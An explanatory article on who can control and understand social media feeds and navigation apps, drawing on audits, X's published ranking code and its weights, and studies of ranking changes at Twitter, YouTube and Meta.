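# Control and opacity in everyday algorithmic systems: social media feeds and navigation apps

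## What it means to control a feed or a route planner

A feed, such as those on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for one user. This software, called a recommender system, predicts which items the user will respond to and shows those first. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze do a similar job for drivers by proposing a route based on the destination and reports of current traffic. Both products make small choices for very many people, many times a day. People disagree about who can still control these systems, and they conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the company that owns the system can control it, whether the person using it can, and whether anyone can see why it produced a given result.

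TikTok's main screen, the For You page, has a "Not interested" control, but some users say that topics keep coming back after they press it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, cite earlier studies that collected such complaints. They then tested the control with sock-puppet accounts, which researchers run to see how a system responds to chosen behaviour. In their first test, the accounts began with a history of watching cooking videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped past them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The researchers could not statistically distinguish this last result from the feed of an account with no such history.

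The control worked while the accounts kept using it. In fifteen longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the researchers made some accounts stop pressing it and start watching the topic again. The topic returned in five of the fifteen, meaning that the account saw significantly more of it than a twin account that had kept pressing. Where accounts had only skipped videos, the topic returned in eleven of fifteen. These results don't prove that the users who complained were wrong. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a real drop can still fall short of what a person expects from a control with that label. TikTok also puts the control in the share menu or behind a long press, where some users may never find it.

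The other case is Haywood Avenue, a residential street in Piscataway, New Jersey, where lines of waiting cars stretch for blocks. Local officials say that navigation apps divert drivers bound for Interstate 287 onto the street to save them a few minutes at rush hour, according to CBS News' *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood*. One resident told the broadcaster that a neighbour had waited more than 20 minutes to get out of her driveway. The police put up signs, and the mayor, Brian Wahler, said that the state had contacted companies such as Waze without success. CBS News does not report how many of the drivers were following an app, so the evidence that apps are to blame comes from the accounts of officials and residents.

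Leonia, a New Jersey borough a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, influenced the apps by restricting traffic on its own roads. WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018) reports that in January 2018 the borough banned non-residents from most of its roads during rush hours; BTPM (2018) put the number of restricted side streets at 60. The borough's police chief, Tom Rowe, had discovered that the app drops side streets from its shortcuts where a community passes a law against through traffic, according to CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps*. Because the route planner had to take the new rules into account, Leonia did not need to persuade the company.

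### Four questions about control

Controllability is how far a given party can move a system's output in an intended direction, at what cost and for how long. Technical papers also call it steerability, and researchers have built formal measures of it. In ordinary words, a claim that somebody controls a feed or a route planner needs an answer to four questions:

1. Who steers?
2. Which output do they steer?
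3. How far does it move?
4. How long does the change last?

When people talk about controlling a feed or a route planner, they most often leave out which output they mean. A TikTok user who marks cooking videos "Not interested" changes the share of cooking in her own feed but has no control over anyone else's. A driver can tick "Avoid toll roads" in Waze, which will then choose a longer route if necessary, according to SlashGear's *How To Fix 7 Of The Most Common Problems With Waze*, but the driver has no setting for the number of cars on Haywood Avenue.

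The size of the change matters because two controls can both work and still differ greatly in effect. Skipping and pressing both reduced the cooking content in the TikTok feed, as intended, but skipping cut it roughly in half, while pressing removed more than four-fifths of it.

It is hard to judge how long a user's instruction to a feed should last. Pressing "Not interested" is an explicit signal, a deliberate instruction. Watching a video is an implicit signal, which the system treats as a sign of preference. If a user presses "Not interested" on a topic for a while and later starts watching it again, the two signals conflict, and the topic's return could be described as either a loss of control or control working properly. Watch time alone does not show which description fits, because a person who is trying to avoid betting and gives in one evening would want the earlier instruction to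 hold, while a person who has taken up cooking again would not.

Control also takes effort. A TikTok user has to find a buried menu item and show some persistence. Leonia imposed a $200 fine on drivers without a resident's tag and had a police force of 18 officers to enforce it.

### Opacity and predictability

Opacity is the lack of access to, or understanding of, the reasons for a system's output. Some of it is secrecy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum that social media companies hold the facts about what feeds do to people in their private records. He said those records cover trillions of clicks, swipes and likes a week, and that even the oversight board Facebook set up cannot access the company's internal data.

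Some of the opacity comes from a lack of technical knowledge among the people who want to judge these systems. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that companies discuss their recommender systems fairly openly at academic and industry conferences. Well-known research papers describe much of how feeds work. Few policymakers, journalists or users read them, and the details that interest engineers differ somewhat from those that matter to everyone else.

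Some of the opacity also comes from the way the models learn. Narayanan's example is matrix factorisation, a technique that became prominent through a contest Netflix opened in 2006 to improve its film recommendations. The method takes a table of viewers' film ratings, works out a set of hidden attributes for the films and a matching set of tastes for the viewers, and uses the two to predict ratings. One attribute may correspond to comedy, but the method does not label it, because a label would not improve the prediction. Disclosure would end secrecy and teaching would help people who lack technical knowledge, but even a fully trained engineer with complete access to the system would find attributes without names.

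An algorithmic system can be opaque but controllable, or transparent but not controllable. TikTok's feed is opaque, but users can steer it within limits. Kaplan and colleagues had to intercept the app's network traffic just to collect the details of each video on the screen, and they never saw the model that ranked the videos, but they could still change the feed through their accounts.

Narayanan used documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked, along with the company's own descriptions, to reconstruct the formula by which Facebook ranked posts from 2018. A learned model predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or reshare a post. The formula multiplies each probability by a fixed number, called an objective weight, adds the results, and adjusts the sum for how close the user is to the poster. Anyone can understand such a formula, though not necessarily the model that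 supplies the probabilities. Facebook meant the formula to favour friends and family over media and brands, but a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, and content that provoked outrage gained reach. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the comment weight high, which Narayanan suspects rewarded posts that started arguments. He thinks it "quite possible" that this fix backfired as the original change had, but says that nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents. His explanation is that a platform is a complex system, like road traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down.

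Predictability, meaning how well someone can forecast the output before it appears, is a separate matter. The residents of Haywood Avenue can forecast the queue very well but can do little about it. An owner may be in the reverse position. Narayanan simulated a platform that quietly demotes a post, so that each user who has it in the feed is somewhat less likely to see it. A 10% cut in that probability left the post's reach almost unchanged, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. He warns against reading anything into the particular numbers, which come from a simplified model, but the result illustrates how an owner can have a great deal of control over a post's reach and still not know beforehand what a small adjustment will do.

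### The parties

The owner is the company that runs the system and sets its objective, and the user is the person who scrolls the feed or follows the route. People who post for a living are also users, but they want to control their reach. In Narayanan's view, they have less control over it when a platform relies more on prediction and less on who follows whom.

Many of the people these systems affect do not use them, or are not using them at the moment when it matters. A resident stuck in her driveway, for example, is affected by other people's apps. *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn* (Kast and Oldani, 2026) describes a Michigan man who complained in November 2026 that he could not get the apps to stop doing this. Such people have no account settings or other controls in the app that they can use to change what it does.

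The outsiders affected by a feed are harder to identify, and Narayanan gives a reason why the feed's owners may miss them even when they look. Companies test a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing that group with the rest. The comparison assumes that what happens to one user doesn't affect the others. If a feed damages an election or a newspaper's standards, the damage reaches people who never open the app as well as both groups of users, so the two groups may look the same.

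Public authorities can act for those outsiders, or for users, through law. Leonia's council is a small example, and the European Union is a large one. The EU's Digital Services Act sets out the duties of online platforms, including some that concern their recommender systems. An authority's power is also limited, and more control for one party can easily mean less control, or at least more traffic, for another. Wahler was considering a ban on some left turns in Piscataway, but worried that it would only push the traffic into a different neighbourhood.

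### Three views of who is in charge

Russell argues that feeds are an early example of software that pursues its objective in ways its makers did not intend. Designers expected a system that maximises clicks to show people more of what they already liked. According to the New Statesman's summary of his BBC Reith Lectures, the systems instead learned to change users, because it is easier to find things that a more predictable person will click on. In the World Economic Forum interview, he called this a by-product and gave the companies the benefit of the doubt about their motives. He based the claim on mathematical models he had built with colleagues, and described the data available to outsiders as suggestive but "not conclusive". He argued that when a system earns a great deal of money, there is pressure to leave it alone, though he did not say that owners are unable to change course.

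Others think that talk of runaway algorithms excuses platform owners. In the opinion piece *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules*, de Seta and Friedman (2025) argue that people write the rules and that companies know very well what those rules are likely to do. They say that since buying Twitter, now X, Elon Musk has repeatedly altered its recommender system to spread his own posts. Ordinary users mostly lack such power, but de Seta and Friedman attribute this to the owners' choice rather than the technology. They point to Bluesky, a social network where users can build their own feeds or choose feeds made by others.

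Narayanan treats recommender systems as ordinary technology. He thinks people understand feeds as they understand cars, even though many of the details are proprietary. At their core, he says, nearly all feeds estimate how users similar to a given user engaged with posts similar to a given post. He considers secrecy about the details a serious problem, but a separate one from the systems being hard to understand. Yet he says engineers have "very little" control over the effects of their systems.

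He therefore agrees with de Seta and Friedman that feeds are less mysterious than their reputation suggests, but they disagree about what follows. Both accounts draw on Facebook's internal documents. De Seta and Friedman recount that the company gave extra weight to reactions such as "Angry" until its own research found that the policy was showing people a lot of misinformation and clickbait. It then demoted such posts. The reversal is good evidence that Facebook could change the rule, but not that it knew the rule's effect, since its researchers had to discover it. Musk's case, if the account of it is right, concerns a much narrower output. Raising one man's posts takes a change to one rule, while making a whole platform less angry depends on how its users, and everyone who writes for them, respond to the change.

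## How a feed ranks posts, and which settings the owner holds

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish substantial parts of its ranking code, so most of what outsiders know in detail about how a feed works concerns X. Twitter published the code of its original system in March 2023, and X updated it in 2025. In January 2026 X published the code of a rebuilt system, which it extended in May and August. Both systems produce the For You timeline, X's default feed. Their code does not show how Facebook, YouTube or TikTok rank posts today.

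### One post through the pipeline

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced an example reply through the 2025 version of the older code, from a user with a paid blue checkmark to a viewer who does not follow that user.

The pipeline begins with candidate retrieval, which selects a small enough number of posts to score one by one. When the viewer opens the timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 posts. Some are in-network, from accounts the viewer follows, and the rest are out-of-network. The reply is out-of-network, so it can be ranked only if one of about 35 sources that look for posts by strangers finds it.

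The software then removes duplicates, along with posts that the viewer has already seen or that are more than 48 hours old. It looks up information about the remaining posts, such as whether the author has a checkmark and how closely the post matches the viewer's interests. If X has switched the option on, the software also fetches labels that Grok, the company's large language model, has attached to each post.

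A model called Navi then estimates the probability of each of 15 things this viewer might do with the reply, such as liking or reposting it. A formula combines the probabilities into a score. Two multipliers reduce the score, one because the viewer doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Each is 0.75 by default, so together they reduce the score to 0.5625 of its original value.

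After scoring, a second set of filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. The last step mixes the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, including advertisements and suggested accounts to follow, which go into fixed positions.

In the newer system, advertising can also change the order of posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, reports that the default program for placing ads separates the ranked posts into those that are safe for a brand to appear beside and those that are not. The program then arranges the feed so that each ad sits next to compatible posts. A post's place on the screen therefore depends partly on a commercial rule that is not part of its score.

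### The scoring formula

The formula in the middle of the pipeline is a weighted sum, as Facebook's was in 2018:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The owner writes the objective weights into a configuration file. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe predicting reactions as a forecasting task and setting the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

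In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5, according to Li and Gao. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for a report. (An early analysis, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, valued a reply at 27 retweets, but with these weights it is 27 likes.)

Suppose a viewer is quite likely to like post A but unlikely to reply to it. Post B is more provocative, and the viewer is more likely to reply to it and to report it. The probabilities below are invented.

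| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1000 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0250 |
| Reply | 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.1350 | 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.4050 |
| Report | 0.0001 × −369 = −0.0369 | 0.0005 × −369 = −0.1845 |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.198 | 0.246 |
| Score if the reply weight is 5 | 0.113 | −0.010 |

With the 2023 weights, post B ranks first, although the viewer is four times as likely to like A and five times as likely to report B. If the owner cuts the reply weight to 5 and changes nothing else, A ranks first. The order switches when the reply weight drops below about 11.1.

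X has made this cut. The weights it published in August 2026 still give a like 0.5, but a reply now gets 5 and a report −234. With these weights, post A would score 0.127 and post B 0.058. Such reversals may be uncommon among real posts, however. Li and Gao tried the 2026 weights in a simulation they built from tweets about the 2024 US election, and the order of the posts barely changed. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.995, where 1 means identical. Their simulation predicted only replies, retweets, likes and quotes, so it does not cover the large negative weights that lower post B's score in the example.

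The negative weights caused some confusion when X published them. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), lists many of the new values. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, sending the post in a direct message 5, and following its author 4. The weight is −43.2 for pressing "Not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author and −58.8 for muting the author. Because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, people began to say that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction to the code the next day.

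The weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has received. X's developers say that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be very large to affect the score. At that ratio, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. A weight's influence therefore also depends on how common the action is, which the owner does not set.

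Because the formula adds its terms together, any predicted action can make up for the lack of any other at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. With the 2023 weights, 27 extra percentage points of like probability offset the loss of one percentage point of reply probability. The owner can change the rate, but as long as the formula is a sum, a post can rank highly on likes alone.

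Li and Gao argue that this helps low-credibility news sources, whose posts draw more quick reactions and fewer replies. In their comparison of tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, retweets and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility sources, and 46.4% for tweets linking to high-credibility ones.

They then changed the formula itself. Their version multiplies the sum by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks when the weighted probabilities of a reply and a quote fall below a threshold:

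score = sum × σ((S − θ) / scale)

Here S is the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the scale sets how abruptly it rises. In the simulation, the new formula cut low-credibility tweets' share of total exposure by about 8% once the threshold reached 2. Li and Gao also tried 2,083 sets of weights in the ordinary sum. About three-quarters of them widened the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source, and only 1% achieved at least half of the new formula's reduction.

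If these results hold outside the simulation, choosing the formula gives the owner a kind of control that setting the weights cannot. One reason for caution is that Li and Gao count replies as thoughtful engagement because they take effort to write, but angry replies take effort too. Narayanan had the same worry about Facebook's comment weight.

### From hand-built features to Phoenix

A feature is a piece of information about a post, its author or its viewer that a model takes as input. Twitter's 2023 ranking model used several thousand features. Engineers had designed some by hand, such as TweepCred, a reputation score from 0 to 100. Twitter computed this score by applying PageRank, a method known for ranking web pages, to the network of who follows whom. The calculation gave verified accounts the highest possible starting weight.

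Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code already contained an alternative ranking model called Phoenix, switched off by default. The system that X published on 20 January 2026 is built around Phoenix. Its official repository, x-algorithm, is on the code-sharing site GitHub under the account of SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Musk had promised new versions every month, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, but the next large update came on 15 May.

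Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. In the documentation for the May update, X (2026) says its engineers adapted the transformer code from Grok-1, an openly released version of Grok, for recommendation. Phoenix produces probabilities, as Navi did, and does not write text or give opinions about posts.

Phoenix first helps retrieve candidate posts. One network turns the viewer's features and engagement history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for every post. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total means a good match, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. Posts from accounts the viewer follows arrive separately, from a store of recent posts called Thunder.

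A second Phoenix model then ranks the candidate posts. It uses the viewer's past likes, replies, shares and other actions to predict how the viewer will respond to each one. In May, X listed 15 predictions. Eleven cover actions such as liking a post, opening a photo, lingering on the post or following its author, and the other four cover pressing "Not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. By August the model made about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, including how many seconds the viewer would spend on the post.

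Phoenix can use the viewer's history when it scores a post, but not the other candidate posts. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on which others are in its batch, and X can store the scores for reuse. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes. Someone who refreshes the feed within that time may get posts from the same pool, with scores that don't reflect what she has just done.

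The main difference from the older design is that Phoenix learns which patterns in a person's history tend to come before a like, a reply or a block, instead of relying on engineers to decide what matters. To use a feature like TweepCred, engineers have to assume that an author's reputation affects what people want to read, write a program that computes it and keep the result up to date. X's stated reason for the change is that it makes the company's data pipelines and servers much less complicated.

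### Is everything hand-built gone?

X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. Heuristics here are rules written by engineers, such as one that lowers the scores of posts by strangers. By this account, the system's models no longer take any hand-engineered features as input, but some handwritten rules remain around them.

Even the first half of the claim is slightly overstated. X says the retrieval model takes in "user features" as well as engagement history. The May update also added programs that look up engagement counts, language codes and a score for how much two accounts' follows overlap or connect. Some of this data serves other purposes, such as placing advertisements, and the documentation lists none of it as an input to the ranking model. The claim is more plausible for that model than for the whole system.

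Many of the rules remain. The May documentation includes adjustments for author diversity and out-of-network posts, both of which change a post's score after Phoenix has run. The August code gives their values. An author's first post in the feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, and the third keeps 43.75%, with the share for later posts falling towards a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as in the older code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts that the viewer does follow.

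The blog post describes several other rules in the August code:

- If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the software squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero. Post B, with its −0.010, would rank below every post with a positive total but would not disappear.
- One post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
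- An original post by someone with whom the viewer has a mutual follow gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5.
- A final step works on roughly the top 150 posts and trades some score for variety. One number, currently 0.65, sets the balance. At 1 only the score would count, and at 0 only variety.

The mutual-follow rule can reverse the earlier ranking. With the August weights, post A scored 0.127 and post B 0.058. If B is an original post by a mutual follow and A is not, B's score rises to 0.508, about four times A's. The learned model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the order changes only because of a rule that engineers wrote by hand.

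### What the owner can still set

X can still change the weights without retraining the model. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer counted 30 weights, all set to 0.0 by default, which would give every post a score of zero. X supplies the real values while the system is running, and they can differ between groups of users in an experiment, so two people's feeds may have different objectives on the same day.

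X can also turn each candidate source on or off and set how many posts it contributes. The August code contains an option, off by default, that multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.00001 for new users. Turning it on would fill their feeds almost entirely with posts from accounts they follow, whatever Phoenix predicted about other posts.

Filters give the owner the most direct control, because a filtered post cannot appear in the feed. X filters posts by strangers more strictly. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author exempts that author's posts from 26 checks. Some of the spam detectors are tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch innocent posts. X can tolerate such mistakes more easily in recommendations than in posts that someone has asked to receive. The code also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which keeps certain posts out of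 recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law. Such a rule would be hard to enforce by adjusting weights, because lowering a post's score makes it less likely to appear but doesn't rule it out.

But a filter's accuracy depends on the label that triggers it, and Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of "slop", "spam" or "low quality" in the 2025 release. Grok assigns these labels, and the rest of the code only receives the result. X can change Grok's instructions, but it cannot tell from the filter's code which posts a new instruction will catch.

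The owner also chooses the training data, which may matter more than the choice of model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observes that two models of different designs trained on the same data usually behave more alike than two models of the same design trained on different data, because the data contain the patterns of behaviour that the model uses. X makes one such choice in how it treats reports. According to Antipov, a report counts towards ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have less effect on its ranking. The effect of a change to the data is harder to foresee than the effect of a filter, because it depends on what the model learns.

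The owner can no longer directly set how much a particular fact about a post or its author counts, such as whether the author has a paid checkmark. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers with blue checkmarks by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else, and an engineer could read and change those numbers. Bekavac and Mayer found that by 2025 the multipliers no longer ran and the checkmark had become an input to the ranking model. The model might raise or lower a post's score because of the checkmark, by an amount that isn't written in the code. To measure the effect, X's engineers would have to run the model on the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

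Replacing named features with a history of engagement further reduces the engineers' control over ranking. If they decided that TweepCred helped famous accounts too much, they could remove it and retrain the model. Phoenix may have learned to favour the same accounts from the histories of people who like their posts, and it has no reputation input to remove. The difference is one of degree, since the 2023 model was also a neural network and nobody could tell what each of its several thousand features did. X can still add a rule after the model, as it did for mutual follows. Such a rule moves scores in a known direction, but the engineers may not know how far the model was already moving them that way.

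Meta is moving in a similar direction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising, as Bekavac and Mayer report. This could mean at least two things, both of which X has done. X has borrowed the design of a language model to predict what people will do, and it has separately used a language model to read and label posts. The owner steers a predictive model mainly through weights and training data. When a language model labels posts, the owner can write instructions in ordinary words, such as what should count as spam, but then has to check whether the model applies them as intended.

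## What happened when owners changed their ranking

Owners have often changed their weights, filters and labels, and for some of these changes there is evidence of what the feed showed afterwards. The questions in each case are whether the output changed as the owner intended, by how much, with what side effects, and how quickly the owner could undo the change. The evidence comes from the companies, leaks and researchers' own measurements.

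### A boost for one account

In February 2023, Elon Musk's tweet about the Super Bowl appeared on screens 9.1 million times, while President Joe Biden's appeared nearly 29 million times. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and leaked documents, reports that about 80 Twitter staff worked on the problem after Musk's deputies threatened their jobs. Within a day, they deployed code that let his tweets skip the filters and multiplied the tweets' scores by 1,000. The code also exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed.

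Musk said such reports were false. In *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024) found that impressions of his tweets rose far above their usual level from 13 to 16 February, while Biden's did not. The proportion of impressions that led to a like stayed the same, so the tweets had not become more appealing. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared how many tweets by each author appeared in users' ranked and chronological timelines. Musk's account gained far more from the ranking than any other. A popular account that posts a lot might score highly on this measure without special treatment, but the sudden jump in impressions is harder to explain that way. Platformer's sources are the only evidence for the factor of 1,000.

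The boost therefore seems to have worked quickly. It was also easy to reduce, and Platformer reported a lower multiplier within about a day. But it caused a backlash. On 15 February, #BlockElon became the top trending hashtag on Twitter, and Gravino and colleagues found that many people who used it stopped retweeting Musk. Some engineers had suspected that earlier blocks and mutes were one reason for his falling reach, so the boost may have worsened the problem it was meant to solve.

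TikTok has a more routine way of promoting particular posts. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes leaked documents about "heating", in which staff push a video into For You feeds until it reaches a certain number of views. This gives the owner about as much control as possible, because staff choose the number of views directly instead of adjusting a ranking weight that might produce it.

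### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about 9/11. It said the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site and that it would not remove any of them.

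To find the videos, YouTube first had outside evaluators judge a sample, with up to nine opinions on each video and doctors assessing some medical claims. The company then trained models on these judgements to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. In December 2019, YouTube reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* that the time US viewers spent watching such content through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had dropped by 70% on average.

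Outsiders can collect YouTube's recommendations, although they can't check watch time. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) gathered more than 8 million recommendations over 15 months, starting from over a thousand popular news and information channels. They used a classifier to estimate the proportion of recommended videos that promoted conspiracy theories. It peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in June 2019, which they considered mostly consistent with the company's claims. But when they gave more weight to recommendations next to popular videos, the proportion began to rise again after May 2019. By February 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the policy.

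The 70% and 40% figures are compatible because YouTube measured viewing, while Faddoul and colleagues measured recommendations to logged-out viewers, which did not reflect anyone's history. YouTube's figure covers four weeks ending on 14 October 2019, so we can't tell from it whether the drop lasted. Both comparisons may somewhat overstate the policy's effect, because it began just after a boom in conspiracy videos that might have faded anyway.

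The reduction was also uneven. Faddoul and colleagues found that YouTube recommended few videos about the three subjects it had named, but still regularly recommended videos about other theories, such as the claim that climate change is a hoax. They suspected that well-publicised subjects got closer scrutiny. YouTube could presumably undo the policy easily, since the videos were still on the site, but keeping it effective is harder because people upload new videos that the models have to recognise.

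### Meta turns politics down, and up again

In February 2021 Stepanov and Gupta (2021), two product directors at Facebook, announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that the company would show less political content. It would begin with a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, and survey them about the result. The company reported later changes in updates to the post. By August 2021 it was testing a lower weight for predicted comments and shares on political posts, and it warned publishers that they might lose traffic. It applied the change worldwide in July 2022. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed the policy.

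Leaked documents indicate that Meta went further than it said. The updates describe "less emphasis" on comments and shares, but Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes an internal document that begins "We take away all weight" and reports that people used Facebook less as a result. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Meta also tried demoting everything on "sensitive" topics more harshly. News publishers such as CNN and Fox News lost views, and users complained more about misinformation. An internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion had a "high and inefficient cost", and by summer 2022 Meta had chosen a more gradual approach. These accounts draw on one Wall Street Journal investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other.

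Independent researchers have found large falls in attention to the affected pages. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions to the posts, such as likes, fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations posted about as much as before. Reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of restaurants and sports leagues, rose over the same period, so it is unlikely that people had simply lost interest in Facebook.

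The 78% drop probably overstates the policy's effect, because it is measured from a period that included the 2020 presidential election, when a typical news post drew about 2,400 reactions. In the two years before that period, the average was about 1,550, and the drop from there to the low point of about 520 is two-thirds.

In Italy, *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) measured views directly, using Meta's research library. It compared politicians with a group of "extremist" accounts, mostly pages hostile to established institutions and sceptical of vaccines.

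| | Re-elected members of parliament | Extremist accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views per post, January to September 2021 | 53,368 | 12,529 |
| Views per post, January 2023 to March 2025 | 14,869 | 9,484 |
| Views per post after March 2025 | 34,918 | 9,218 |
| Change in number of posts, first period to second | −26.4% | +61.5% |
| Total weekly views, first period | 127.5 million | 43.4 million |
| Total weekly views, second period | 25.1 million | 49.3 million |

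Views per post fell for both groups, as Meta intended, but the extremist accounts posted so much more that their total views increased. Lowering each post's score does not limit how much attention an account can gain by posting more often. Giglietto suggests that the accounts may have been making up for lost views. But they posted even more after Meta reversed the policy, 140.5% above their original rate, so that can't be the whole explanation.

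It is also uncertain how much of the politicians' loss the policy caused. Views of their posts first dropped sharply around 19 September 2021, ten months before the worldwide rollout, and Facebook had not named Italy as a test country by then. A test on a small percentage of users could not have halved an average politician's views. Either Meta applied the change in Italy earlier and more widely than it announced, or something else caused part of the drop. A second drop, in January 2023, came after an Italian election, when interest in politics would have faded anyway.

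Unlike Talaga and colleagues, Giglietto had no comparison group outside politics, so a general decline in the reach of pages would look like an effect of the policy. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, suggested that Reels, Meta's short videos, may have played a part.

The evidence for Instagram is more limited. A study by the advocacy group Accountable Tech found that progressive accounts had 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content (Clanton, 2024). The study covered only six accounts, according to Tech Policy Press, and Meta replied that other factors could explain the decline.

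Reversing the policy only partly restored the politicians' view counts. Meta announced the reversal on 7 January 2025, but view counts rose clearly only about two months later and recovered to 65% of their original level. In the United States, Talaga and colleagues found a quicker rise in reactions, but only for news outlets of low and medium quality. They could not tell whether the new ranking favoured those outlets or whether the start of Donald Trump's presidency had drawn more attention to them.

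Reactions may also overstate the recovery. After the reversal, the Italian politicians' posts drew about 1,200 reactions on average, up from 948 before the policy, even though they had fewer views. If American news followed the same pattern, its reactions could have recovered while much of its audience had not.

The recovery may have been incomplete because of how recommender systems learn. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a recommender system learns from users' responses to posts it has chosen for them. After more than three years of showing less politics, Facebook's models would have had fewer responses to political posts to learn from. Some of the audience may also have lost the habit of reading them. Neither explanation has been tested on the Italian data, and Meta may have left some limits in place.

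### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook said the goal of its 2018 formula, described earlier, was "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg said one reason for the change was research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being.

Facebook's researchers found that the change was making the feed "an angrier place", according to Columbia Journalism Review's summary of a Wall Street Journal report on leaked memos. Publishers and political parties had begun to favour outrage and sensationalism in their posts, which drew more comments and reactions, and the ranking then gave those posts more reach. The memos also recorded that some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

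According to the News Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company's ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. He may be right, but Facebook's researchers made a narrower claim in their memos, that the new ranking rewarded angry posts. They could also be right, even if society would have become more divided without the change.

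Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, offer some evidence from outside the company. They collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and analysed more than 190 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. In the first year after the 2018 change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than their model predicted without the change. By the fourth year it was 22.1% higher. The number of political posts hardly changed, so the number of other posts must have fallen.

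A more natural reading of this increase is that non-political pages published less, perhaps because posting had become less worthwhile. Zaman and colleagues interpret it as Facebook filtering out non-political posts, but they counted what pages published rather than what the feed showed, and a lower ranking does not delete a post. If politics made up 18% of posts beforehand, their average for the whole decade, a 15.5% increase in its share would imply about 16% fewer non-political posts. The longer-term figures are less reliable because the pandemic and the 2020 election also fell within those four years and could have made pages more political.

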